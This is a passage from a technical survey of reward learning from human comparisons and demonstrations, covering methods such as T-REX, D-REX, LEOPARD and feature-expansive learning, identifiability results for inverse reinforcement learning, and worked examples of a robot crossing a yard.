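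Policies trained on reward networks that predicted new comparisons almost perfectly still did badly. They did worse when irrelevant inputs correlated with the preferred behaviour, when some of the answers were wrong, or when the inputs left out part of the state. Training a policy on a mistaken reward led it to situations unlike those in the comparisons, with high predicted reward but low true reward.

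An example from the yard shows why a reward can predict new comparisons accurately and still be wrong. Suppose the robot's motor hums at a certain pitch on short routes, and in 95 of 100 comparisons the judge picks the run with more humming. A reward that counts only humming is right 95% of the time, and about as often on new comparisons from the same batch of runs. But a robot trained on it will soon learn to hum while standing still. The accuracy test misses this problem because the original runs never separated humming from progress.

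A short list of hand-made features would have left out humming, but it might have left out flowers too. New comparisons help once the robot has begun to stand and hum, as they did in Pong. They help less if the judge can't see what has gone wrong, or if the trained robot is already working in somebody's garden.

### Asking people about the features

People usually know why they prefer one trajectory to another, but a comparison doesn't record the reason. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) therefore asks people both which trajectory they prefer and how important features are, and treats both answers as evidence about the same weights. In simulation and with real users, combining the questions extracted information faster and produced robots that matched people's preferences better. Users also reported a better experience of training the robot. Learning that a feature doesn't matter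 is as informative as many comparisons, because the preference should stay the same however that feature changes.

These questions concern features already on the list, while *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), by Andreea Bobu, Marius Wiggert and colleagues, lets a person add a new one. The robot starts with some hand-made features and accepts physical corrections. When its features can't explain a correction, it asks the person for a feature trace, in which the person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak.

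The owner of the yard could teach the robot about noise under the bedroom window by starting it there and leading it away. The noise feature should fall at every step, so any two points on the trace form a comparison, and a trace of 100 points gives 4,950 comparisons. A small network learns the feature from these pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. The robot then adds the new feature to its weighted sum and goes back to learning weights from corrections.

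On a robot arm with seven joints and in a simulated user study, this took less data than learning the whole reward from demonstrations with a neural network, and the learned reward generalised better. The comparisons within a trace concern one feature at a time, so the learner is less likely to pick up an irrelevant feature. But the person has to know which feature is missing and be able to guide the robot through a range of its values, which is easy for distance from a window but hard for "driving considerately".

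In *SIRL: Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning* (2023), Bobu and colleagues show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike, instead of asking the person to name the feature. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the two similar trajectories closer together and the third list farther away. An owner shown route D, which goes through the flower bed, and two slightly different versions of route B will set D apart if flowers matter, even though D has the same step and grass counts.

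The answer doesn't show whether trampling flowers is good or bad. Comparisons show that afterwards, and they are needed only to fit a reward to features that already separate the cases. In simulation and in a user study, these features generalised better than features learned without human input or from data meant to teach the full reward, although Bobu and colleagues concede that they were far from perfect. A person can also call two runs alike for reasons unrelated to the task, such as their speed on the screen.

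### Shared features and personal weights

Features that one person has taught may serve for others, who can then differ in their weights. André Barreto, Vincent Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. The reward that person h gives to answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Everyone shares the feature network φ, but each person has their own weights w_h. Training fits both the network and the weights to comparisons from many people. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, so the problem has the same form as the one Sadigh and colleagues studied.

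Even with three routes, two people can need separate weights. One owner of the yard counts 1 per step and 3 per grass cell, so routes A, B and C total 8, 11 and 16, and A is best because its total is lowest. The other owner counts 3 per step and 1 per grass cell, which gives 24, 17 and 16, so C is best. If each owner answers half of the questions according to the Bradley-Terry model, together they choose B over A 52% of the time and B over C 63% of the time. A single reward fitted to the pooled answers ranks B highest, though neither owner likes it best. Fitting one reward also means treating the owners' disagreement as carelessness, because the pooled answers look like those of one judge who can hardly tell the routes apart.

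Barreto and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary reward model and with other ways of personalising one. Their model was significantly better than the alternatives where people disagreed a lot, and did as well elsewhere with a simpler design. The shared features limit which of a new person's preferences the model can represent. If no one in the training group cared about flowers, φ may not measure them, and then no choice of weights can capture a new person's preference for flowers.

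Robots can share features between tasks in a similar way. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trains a reward network on data from many tasks so that a handful of comparisons can adapt it to a new one. For example, data about opening windows and drawers could speed up learning a reward for opening a door. The benefit depends on how much the new task has in common with the old ones.

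### The cost of an answer

By 2017, people's time cost more than computing in some of these experiments. Christiano and colleagues put a day of training on an Atari game at about $25, and 5,000 comparisons at about $36 if the judges earned the US minimum wage. Doctors or game designers charge far more. In *Asking Easy Questions*, the robot stops asking when the expected value of an answer no longer exceeds its cost. Research on choosing questions continues, and USC LiRA Lab's *Publications* include a 2026 paper by Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık on making active learning from comparisons more efficient.

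Another way to save time is to collect more information from each judgement. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees all the sampled behaviours at once, arranged in a circular tree with similar ones on the same branch. The judge picks two groups, watches the videos side by side, moves any in the wrong group, and says which group comes closer to the desired behaviour. The tree shows the comparisons already made, along with suggestions for new ones, which the judge can ignore.

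The software builds the tree by repeatedly merging the most similar behaviours. It measures similarity after stretching or compressing the recordings in time, so a slow step and a fast one can match. Kompatscher and colleagues preferred the tree to a scatter plot, where the judge would have to draw a line around each group by hand.

In an evaluation with experts, the groupwise method elicited 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. In a separate simulation study on six robot tasks, it raised the return of the final policies by 69.34%. The simulated gain is better evidence that the preferences were useful, but the simulation doesn't account for the fatigue and inattention of a person reviewing a screen full of videos.

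Each preference collected in a group also carries less information than a separate answer. CLRVis, an earlier tool, turned one judgement between a group of five and a group of four into 20 pairs. If one behaviour in the group of five belongs in the other group, up to four of those pairs are wrong in the same direction. The grouping also depends on the designer's choice of similarity measure. Two routes that differ only by a flower bed may be on the same branch, and a judge who compares whole branches could miss the difference.

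## From 2018, using demonstrations and comparisons together

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour for each person. They also note that an agent that explores at random may never reach the interesting parts of a task. The judge then sees only dull clips and can't give much useful feedback, even if asked more questions.

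A demonstration helps with both problems because it shows a long stretch of good behaviour at once. Comparisons can correct the demonstrator's mistakes and reward behaviour that nobody can perform. Kolter and colleagues had already combined a sketched path with corrected footsteps for their quadruped, using features they chose themselves. Most later methods learn the features too.

### Atari games with a head start

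Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from comparisons.

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations and then plays the game.
2. An annotator compares pairs of clips from these first games, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. A reward network learns from the answers.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards.
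5. The agent practises in the game while the annotator compares new clips and the reward network keeps learning.

The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout, and an extra term in its training keeps the estimated value of the expert's actions at least a set margin above that of other actions. The reward network takes screen images as input and learns its own features. In the basic version, the demonstrations influence the reward only by changing which clips the annotator sees. An optional step, called autolabelling, pairs each of the agent's early clips with a clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. The first 500 questions contain 1,000 clips, so this adds 1,000 comparisons without extra work for the annotator.

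Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games for 50 million steps each, with about 1,100 to 6,800 comparisons. A program made most of the comparisons using the game's score, and contractors made the rest. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration was hard, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents with comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, gave a significant improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

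In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance because the demonstrator played poorly. Adding comparisons to imitation helped in every game except Private Eye, according to the paper's results section, but in only seven of the nine games according to its abstract. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the system also used autolabels.

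### Demonstrations as a starting belief

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, still model the reward as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The robot uses demonstrations to form a prior over the weights, then asks for comparisons to narrow them down.

In the earlier Bayesian example of the yard, one crossing by route B moved an observer from equal odds on a grass cell costing 0, 1 or 3 steps to 30%, 65% and 5%. Of the three questions about the routes, "A or C?" now has the highest information gain, about 0.27 bits, against 0.17 for "B or C?" and 0.15 for "A or B?". If the owner answers A, the probabilities become 1%, 85% and 14%. Without the demonstration, the same answer would have made 3 the most likely cost, at 66%. The answer nearly rules out a cost of 0, and the demonstration makes a cost of 3 unlikely, because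 at that cost the robot would probably have gone round the grass.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which can be used when the only demonstrations are bad ones. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward that gives the better ones higher returns. Ten ranked demonstrations give 45 pairs to compare, and cutting them into shorter pieces gives many more. An agent then trains on the learned reward with no further human help. The network learns its own features and doesn't need a record of the demonstrator's actions.

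Brown, Goo and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated walking and running tasks, using demonstrations at several levels of quality. On two of them, HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX did significantly better than the demonstrations at every level. They also compared it with Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, trained on all the demonstrations, and a form of behaviour cloning, trained on only the best one. Neither method uses rankings, and training on a mixture of bad and less bad demonstrations was bound to limit adversarial imitation's performance.

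D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), needs no human rankings. It clones the demonstrator's policy and adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions. It assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse, ranks the resulting runs by their noise level, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

### One objective for every kind of feedback

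Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, criticise the usual practice of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Training on comparisons may erase what the reward network learned from the demonstrations. The network may also never use some of the information in the demonstrations if the agent doesn't explore enough during the first stage. It is also unclear how a two-stage method should use other evidence, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or examples of what not to do.

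Their method, LEOPARD, turns all of this feedback into orderings of trajectories and fits one reward network to them. A comparison puts one clip above another. A positive demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far, and a negative demonstration ranks below it. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, those rankings go in too. For each trajectory τ, the model gives the probability of choosing it from a set that contains τ and everything ranked below it:

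P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))), summed over all τ′ ranked below τ,

where R is the return under the learned reward. (The full version multiplies R by a number that expresses how reliable each source of feedback is.) With only one trajectory below τ, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the sum of −log P(τ) over all the orderings, plus a penalty on rewards that change abruptly from step to step.

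Suppose route B is a positive demonstration, A and C are routes the robot has tried, and a negative demonstration wanders for 12 steps over 6 grass cells. With a penalty of 1 for each step and each grass cell, the returns are −7 for B, −8 for A and C, and −18 for the negative demonstration. The probability of choosing B from all four is 0.58, and A and C are each almost certain to be chosen over the negative demonstration, so the loss is about 0.55. Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that a loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means the reward agrees with every ordering. If any trajectory scored no higher than one ranked below it, its term in the loss alone would be at least log 2.

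A more obvious design would train the model only to choose some demonstration over the agent's runs. The loss can then be small even when one of the demonstrations scores below the agent's current behaviour. If the agent has to learn that kind of behaviour before it can do better, the reward will discourage it from starting. This design also raises the reward of whichever demonstrations the network already scores highly, so the random differences in its initial scores persist.

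Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, running each condition 16 times. In the mixed conditions, they split a fixed budget among the kinds of feedback, so "both" means half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations. AILP is an earlier method that adds comparisons to adversarial imitation, and DeepIRL is Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner's method. For these baselines, the table shows the best result on each task across the several lengths of reward training tried.

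| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP, both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, positive demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| DeepIRL, positive demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
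| LEOPARD, positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD, all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

LEOPARD clearly beats the other two methods when all of them have both kinds of feedback, but it also had rankings of the demonstrations, which the others can't use. The two-stage baseline did worse on every task than DeepIRL with demonstrations alone, which fits the complaint that the second stage destroys what the first one learned. But a baseline that gets worse when comparisons are added may be a poor one. It also differs from the method of Ibarz and colleagues, who pretrained the policy rather than the reward and used the demonstrations throughout training. Brown, Ek and Mullins left out AILP's exploration phase and its way of choosing questions.

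The evidence for mixing feedback is weaker than the evidence for LEOPARD. Adding comparisons to positive demonstrations gave the best score only on Half Cheetah, where the gain of 630 is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference. On Lunar Lander and Ant, demonstrations alone scored higher. Negative demonstrations helped only on Cliff Walking, presumably because a run that steps off the cliff shows what to avoid. Brown, Ek and Mullins write that all three kinds of feedback together did best on that task, but in their results, positive and negative demonstrations without comparisons scored much higher. They also removed extreme runs from the Cliff Walking results, including two of the 16 runs for LEOPARD with both kinds of feedback.

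All the feedback was synthetic. Agents trained on the true reward produced the positive demonstrations, and agents trained on the negated reward produced the negative ones. A person's failed attempt would look quite different from the behavior of an agent trained to minimize the true reward.

### Comparisons for what values mean, demonstrations for who holds them

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the two kinds of evidence different jobs. They want to learn how much weight an agent gives to values such as efficiency and sustainability. They take three things as given:

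- a list of names for the relevant values,
- an understanding of those values that all the agents share,
- a set of features that describe each state and action.

Comparisons teach the system what each value means in practice, in the form of a separate reward network for each value. Demonstrations then teach it each agent's weights. The reward of agent j is

R_j(s, a) = w_j · R_V(s, a),

where R_V lists the rewards for the individual values. The value rewards play the part of learned features, so this is the familiar weighted sum again.

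In their example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as sustainability gives the city route a total of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. This driver takes the motorway even though the city route is more efficient, so knowing which value a choice favours is not enough to infer the weights.

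Adding up values requires knowing how much better one route is than another, so an ordinary comparison isn't enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead ask for a number between 0 and 1 and treat it as an exact Bradley-Terry probability. An answer of 0.73, for example, means that the two routes' returns differ by 1. If the value's reward is linear in p features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough in principle to recover it. Hardly anyone could give such precise answers, and the researchers suggest that people could rate each trajectory on a scale instead.

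The second stage finds each agent's weights by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters weigh professionalism against saving people at all costs. The learned value rewards ordered at least 98.7% of random pairs of trajectories correctly, and the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The second uses a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The learned policies matched the agents' routes exactly, but the learned weights were sometimes far from the true ones. For an agent with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights on sustainability and efficiency lead to the same routes. For that agent, the learned reward still ordered 95% of random pairs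 correctly.

The simulations gave the system favorable conditions. It had 10,000 exact comparisons per value in the first simulation and 7,000 in the second, and it used the agents' known policies instead of a limited set of recordings. The simulated agents also followed a weighted sum of the values, as the method assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not share a single meaning for each value, and that they have not yet tried the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

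### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire's apprentice could beat its expert because a designer had supplied the signs of the weights. T-REX has to get that information from the ranking. If the reward it learns is never wrong by more than e in any state, the best policy for that reward has a true value within 2e/(1 − γ) of the best possible, so it beats any demonstrator who falls short of the best possible by more than that. Even a rough reward may therefore be good enough to beat a poor demonstrator, but the bound guarantees an improvement on a nearly perfect one only if e is very small.

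The difficulty is that the bound on e has to hold in states that no demonstration reached. Suppose the demonstrations are three crossings of the yard that stay on the paving and take 14, 12 and 10 steps, and a judge ranks the shorter ones higher. The simplest reward that fits has a penalty for steps and none for grass, so a robot trained on it takes route C straight across the lawn. If the true penalty for a grass cell is the same as for a paving step, C has a total penalty of 8, which is better than the best demonstration. If it is three times as large, C's total is 16, which is worse than the worst demonstration. The ranking of the demonstrations is the same in both cases. A single comparison between C and one of the demonstrations would reveal the mistake, but T-REX collects no more comparisons once the agent starts to train. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises both T-REX and D-REX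 for keeping the reward fixed when the agent may encounter states that are absent from the demonstrations.

The same paper argues that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. For example, a demonstrator who keeps getting stuck behind a bench might do better with a few random turns. Noise also can't reveal a consistent bad habit. If the demonstrator always makes a pointless detour, noisy runs stray from it, so D-REX learns that the detour is good.

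LEOPARD has a different limitation, which is that its loss ranks positive demonstrations above all the agent's behaviour, including later in training. If the agent overtakes the demonstrator, the reward network learns to score the agent's better runs below the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' autolabels avoid this because they compare demonstrations only with the agent's first attempts. Their agents surpassed the demonstrator in two of the nine games. Enduro, where the demonstrator was poor, was the only game in which the agents were better than the human under every condition.

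Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways of combining one expert demonstration with 100 or 200 comparisons. They adapted the earlier methods to learn from a fixed set of recordings, without any practice. Their own method, SPW, measures how close each step of a clip is to the nearest step of the demonstration and gives closer steps more weight in the clip's return. The table shows success rates averaged over eight robot-arm tasks.

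| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 45% | 42% |
| Policy trained on the demonstration first | 42% | 41% |
| Reward trained on the demonstration first | 30% | 31% |
| D-REX | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

Training either the policy or the reward on the demonstration first did not help, which supports Brown, Ek and Mullins's criticism of working in two stages. D-REX was barely better than comparisons alone. It tended to get worse with more comparisons, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the artificial rankings conflicted with the judge's answers. But the learner that used only comparisons also got worse on five of the eight tasks, so the conflict may not be the cause. With 200 comparisons from real people, D-REX succeeded at closing a box 2% of the time and at sweeping an object into a hole 40% of the time, compared with 56% and 70% for SPW.

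Gao and colleagues designed SPW and adapted its rivals themselves, so this is not a neutral test. It also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because the demonstration came from an expert and their version of D-REX ranks it above ordinary recordings instead of generating a series of increasingly noisy copies.

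## From 2020, what each kind of evidence can determine

LEOPARD can fit demonstrations and comparisons with one loss because both are choices. A demonstrator picks one trajectory from all those they could have taken, and a judge picks one of two. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) had already developed this idea in a general form, which makes it possible to ask how much each kind of choice reveals about the reward.

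### Choosing from two routes or from all of them

The model has two ingredients. One is the set of options the person chose from, and the other is a rule ψ that turns each option into a trajectory. The chance that the person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β × return of ψ(c)) / Σ exp(β × return of ψ(c′)), summed over all options c′,

where β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, and with every possible trajectory as an option it is the maximum entropy model.

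The rule ψ extends the model to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice between trajectories. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it carry on and having it stand still for the rest of the run. An owner who switches the robot off as it nears the flower bed has therefore compared those two trajectories. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path is also evidence, because people must have chosen to walk round it.

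When β is very large, the person always picks the best option, so for a linear reward, choosing c over c′ means that w · (f(c) − f(c′)) ≥ 0. A comparison gives one such inequality, and a demonstration gives one for each trajectory the demonstrator passed over. In the yard, with a positive step penalty p and a grass penalty q of at least zero, the inequalities are as follows.

| Evidence | Inequalities | Range of q/p |
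|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers B to A | 3p ≥ 2q | 0 to 1.5 |
| Judge prefers B to C | 2q ≥ p | 0.5 or more |
| Expert demonstrates B | Both of the above | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Judge ranks B, A, C | Both, and q ≥ p | 1 to 1.5 |
| Judge ranks B, C, A | Both, and q ≤ p | 0.5 to 1 |

One demonstration here gives as much information as two comparisons. But a perfect demonstrator never takes A or C, so no number of its demonstrations can show which of the two is worse, whereas a full ranking does. An imperfect demonstrator can also show this, by taking the worse one less often.

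We learn especially little about a feature from comparing two trajectories that share it. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid in which a robot should reach a goal without crossing a rug. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal shows that the rug is bad but not that the goal is good. A demonstration shows both, since the demonstrator could have stopped before reaching the goal. Similarly, routes A, B and C all cross the yard, so no comparison among them shows that the owner wants the robot to arrive. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. This supports using demonstrations first and then comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues did.

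The demonstrator's larger set of options is also a risk, because the observer has to guess what it contains. Suppose the owner crosses by B without knowing that the lawn is open, and so never considers C. The observer will conclude that the penalty for a grass cell is at least half the penalty for a step, when the owner may not mind grass at all. A judge comparing B with C sees both options, so the observer doesn't have to guess which ones were considered.

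Comparisons can also reveal missing features. If a judge strictly prefers B to route D, which has the same listed counts but crosses the flower bed, the weights must satisfy w · (0, 0) > 0, which is impossible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every choice of weights predicts that the judge will pick B half the time, so the chance of the judge picking B in at least 19 of 20 comparisons is about 1 in 50,000. A judge who does so must care about something missing from the list. Average feature counts can't reveal this, and raw recordings reveal it only if somebody checks the model's predictions route by route.

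### What perfect demonstrations leave open

In the yard, a range of weights fitted the one demonstration. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what would remain uncertain about the reward if the observer knew the expert's policy exactly and the reward could be any function of state and action. Their expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions, as in maximum causal entropy. Such an expert takes every action some of the time, so its policy contains more information about the reward than a perfect expert's.

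The answer is one free number per state. Choose any list of values v(s), and the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) over the next states s′)

produces exactly the policy π, with v as the value of each state. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free. The underlying difficulty is that an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads, and the policy depends only on the combination.

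Changing v changes the reward by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues had described in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where a run ends, and the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose routes B and C share two grass cells and then split at a fork. Let Φ be 5 at the fork and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The robot gets an extra 5 for stepping onto the fork and loses 5 for stepping off it. With p = q = 1, route B still has a total penalty of 7, and A and C still have 8, so nobody can tell from the robot's choice of route whether the bonus is there. In general, shaping changes the return of every complete run from a given start by the same amount.

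Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies however the environment responds to actions, so it does no harm to a robot that trains on the learned reward. But it misleads someone who reads the reward to find out what the expert values, because it makes the fork look attractive in itself. Cao and colleagues note that economists also want the actual reward so they can predict how people will act after a policy changes their circumstances.

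Observing the same expert under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. An agent that cared only about its next step would hurry to the fork if the bonus were real, whereas a patient agent would be indifferent to it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not sufficiently different if one potential in the first and another in the second change the reward in the same way, because both experts' behaviour then fits both the original and the changed reward. Two environments that meet the condition but barely differ can still be useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies then produce large errors in the reward.

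In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues reached a more optimistic result for tasks with a known deadline and deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are deterministic, a maximum entropy expert's behavior always reveals how much better one trajectory is than another, because the log of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference in their returns. Recovering the reward of each state and action also requires solving a set of linear equations, one for each trajectory, and the trajectories must be varied enough to give a unique solution.

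Kim, Shiragur and colleagues show that when every state can be reached from every other and the deadline is distant enough, the rewards can be identified if and only if no number above 1 divides the length of every loop. Suppose a robot on a chessboard floor has to step to a neighbouring cell every time. Every loop then has an even length, and all runs of a given length from the same cell visit the same number of light cells. Adding 1 to the reward of light cells and subtracting 1 from that of dark cells changes the return of all these runs equally, so the change can't be detected. If the robot can also stand still, which adds a loop of length 1, runs of the same length can visit different numbers of light cells and the ambiguity disappears. The researchers advise neuroscientists who study a mouse's motives in a maze to let the mouse stay put.

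The deadline explains why this result doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues' theorem. In an endless task, the expert's policy is the same at every step. Near a deadline, the expert's behaviour changes as fewer steps remain, and on the last step only the immediate reward matters. The observer in effect sees the same agent planning over several different lengths of time.

The argument fails when outcomes are random. If a gale carried the robot to a random cell whatever it did, making one cell worth 10 extra points would not change its choices, so its behaviour could not reveal the bonus.

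Later work on endless tasks leaves the ambiguity unresolved and chooses one reward by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation. Both conventions help by giving the fitting algorithm a single target, but the expert's behaviour supports the chosen reward no better than any other shaped version. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the basic result to continuous states and actions. For a fixed starting distribution and environment, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in places the expert never goes.

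### How far a list of features removes the freedom

The theorems allow the reward to be any function. Requiring it to be a weighted sum of a few listed features leaves far fewer possible rewards, because this usually rules out shaped rewards. For example, no weights on steps and grass can produce a bonus for reaching the fork and an equal penalty for leaving it.

The equations of Kim, Shiragur and colleagues show when the freedom disappears. If feature counts replace each trajectory's visits to individual states, the unknowns are the k weights. Exact differences in return then determine the weights if the differences in feature counts point in k independent directions. In the yard, B differs from A by (−3, 2) and from C by (1, −2). Neither difference is a multiple of the other, so the choice frequencies of an imperfect expert whose mistakes follow the model determine both p and q. This is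 why the ten crossings with frequencies 8, 1 and 1 gave a single solution, in which each penalty is ln 8.

Adding a feature can make the reward ambiguous again. Suppose the designer adds "progress towards the exit", measured in metres and negative when the robot moves away. Every complete route makes the same total progress, so demonstrations in this yard can't determine the feature's weight. This feature is a form of potential shaping. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states by features doesn't significantly change the problem. That is fair when the features can express many potentials, as with one feature per state, but not for two features and three routes.

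A short list provides this certainty because it excludes, by assumption, most of the rewards the expert could have had, including any that involve a missing feature.

### What comparisons can detect

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about many kinds of evidence in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind, they list the changes to the reward that would leave the evidence exactly as it was. They allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. The table gives some of their results for unlimited data from a fixed environment.

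| Evidence | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Trajectories from an imperfect expert | Potential shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, any change in unreachable places |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start, any change in unreachable places |
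| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible events only |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Multiplication by a positive number, changes to impossible events, and in some environments more |

The second row includes an ambiguity that the earlier results did not. An expert's choice at the ditch, where a jump returns 3 or −100 with equal chances, depends only on the average, −48.5. A reward of −48.5 for both outcomes would therefore explain the expert's behaviour equally well. If somebody then narrows the ditch so that every jump succeeds, the true return of a jump is 3, but a robot with the second reward will still walk round. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can make a learned reward take any values wherever the new environment changes what actions lead to. The ambiguity does not arise if reward depends only on the current state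 and action, because the reward is then the same for every outcome.

A judge can directly compare a successful jump with a failed one, which an expert deciding whether to jump can't do. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories therefore determine more than an imperfect expert's trajectories. With unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the judge, adding demonstrations from the same environment would provide no further information. Combining the two helps in practice because comparisons are limited. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

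Noisy judges are also more informative than perfect ones, because how often they make mistakes depends on how far apart the returns are. At the ditch, a perfect judge ranks a successful jump first, walking round second and a failed jump last. That ranking fits returns of 3, 0 and −100 as well as returns of 3, 0 and −1. The average return of a jump is −48.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the ranking doesn't show whether to jump. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a noisy judge would choose the failed jump over the walk 27% of the time if it returned −1, and practically never if it returned −100.

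That advantage depends on unlimited data and on mistakes that follow the formula exactly. If a failed jump returned −50 instead of −100, the judge would prefer it to the walk about twice in 10²² answers. No study will collect enough answers to distinguish −50 from −100 that way. People's mistakes can help measure small differences, but only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the goal is only to compute the best policy in the environment where the learning took place. Skalse and colleagues name error-free comparisons as an exception, for the reason the ditch example illustrates. Their results matter most to someone who wants to interpret the reward or use it elsewhere.

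### Demonstrators who all fall short

Every result so far assumes a formula for the expert's mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the formula with a limit. For each demonstrator, someone declares that the policy's value is within ε of the best possible value. A reward is feasible if this holds for every demonstrator. The method keeps the whole set of feasible rewards and narrows it as more demonstrators are added.

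A simplified version works in the yard. Let the two penalties sum to 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale. One robot always takes A, and its owner vouches that A costs at most 1 more than the best route. Comparing A with B gives

8p − (5p + 2q) ≤ 1, so p ≤ 0.6.

Another robot always takes C, which costs at most 0.5 more than the best route:

(4p + 4q) − (5p + 2q) ≤ 0.5, so p ≥ 0.5.

The step penalty is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. Throughout that range B is the cheapest route, although neither robot ever took it.

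A maximum entropy model fitted to the same recordings, half of which take A and half C, gets the reward badly wrong. It can fit the absence of B only by rewarding both steps and grass. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can happen in general. They construct data for which the error bound for their own method is arbitrarily small, while a maximum entropy method and a ranking method in the style of T-REX both keep a fixed error. These constructed cases show that the older methods can fail, but not how often they do.

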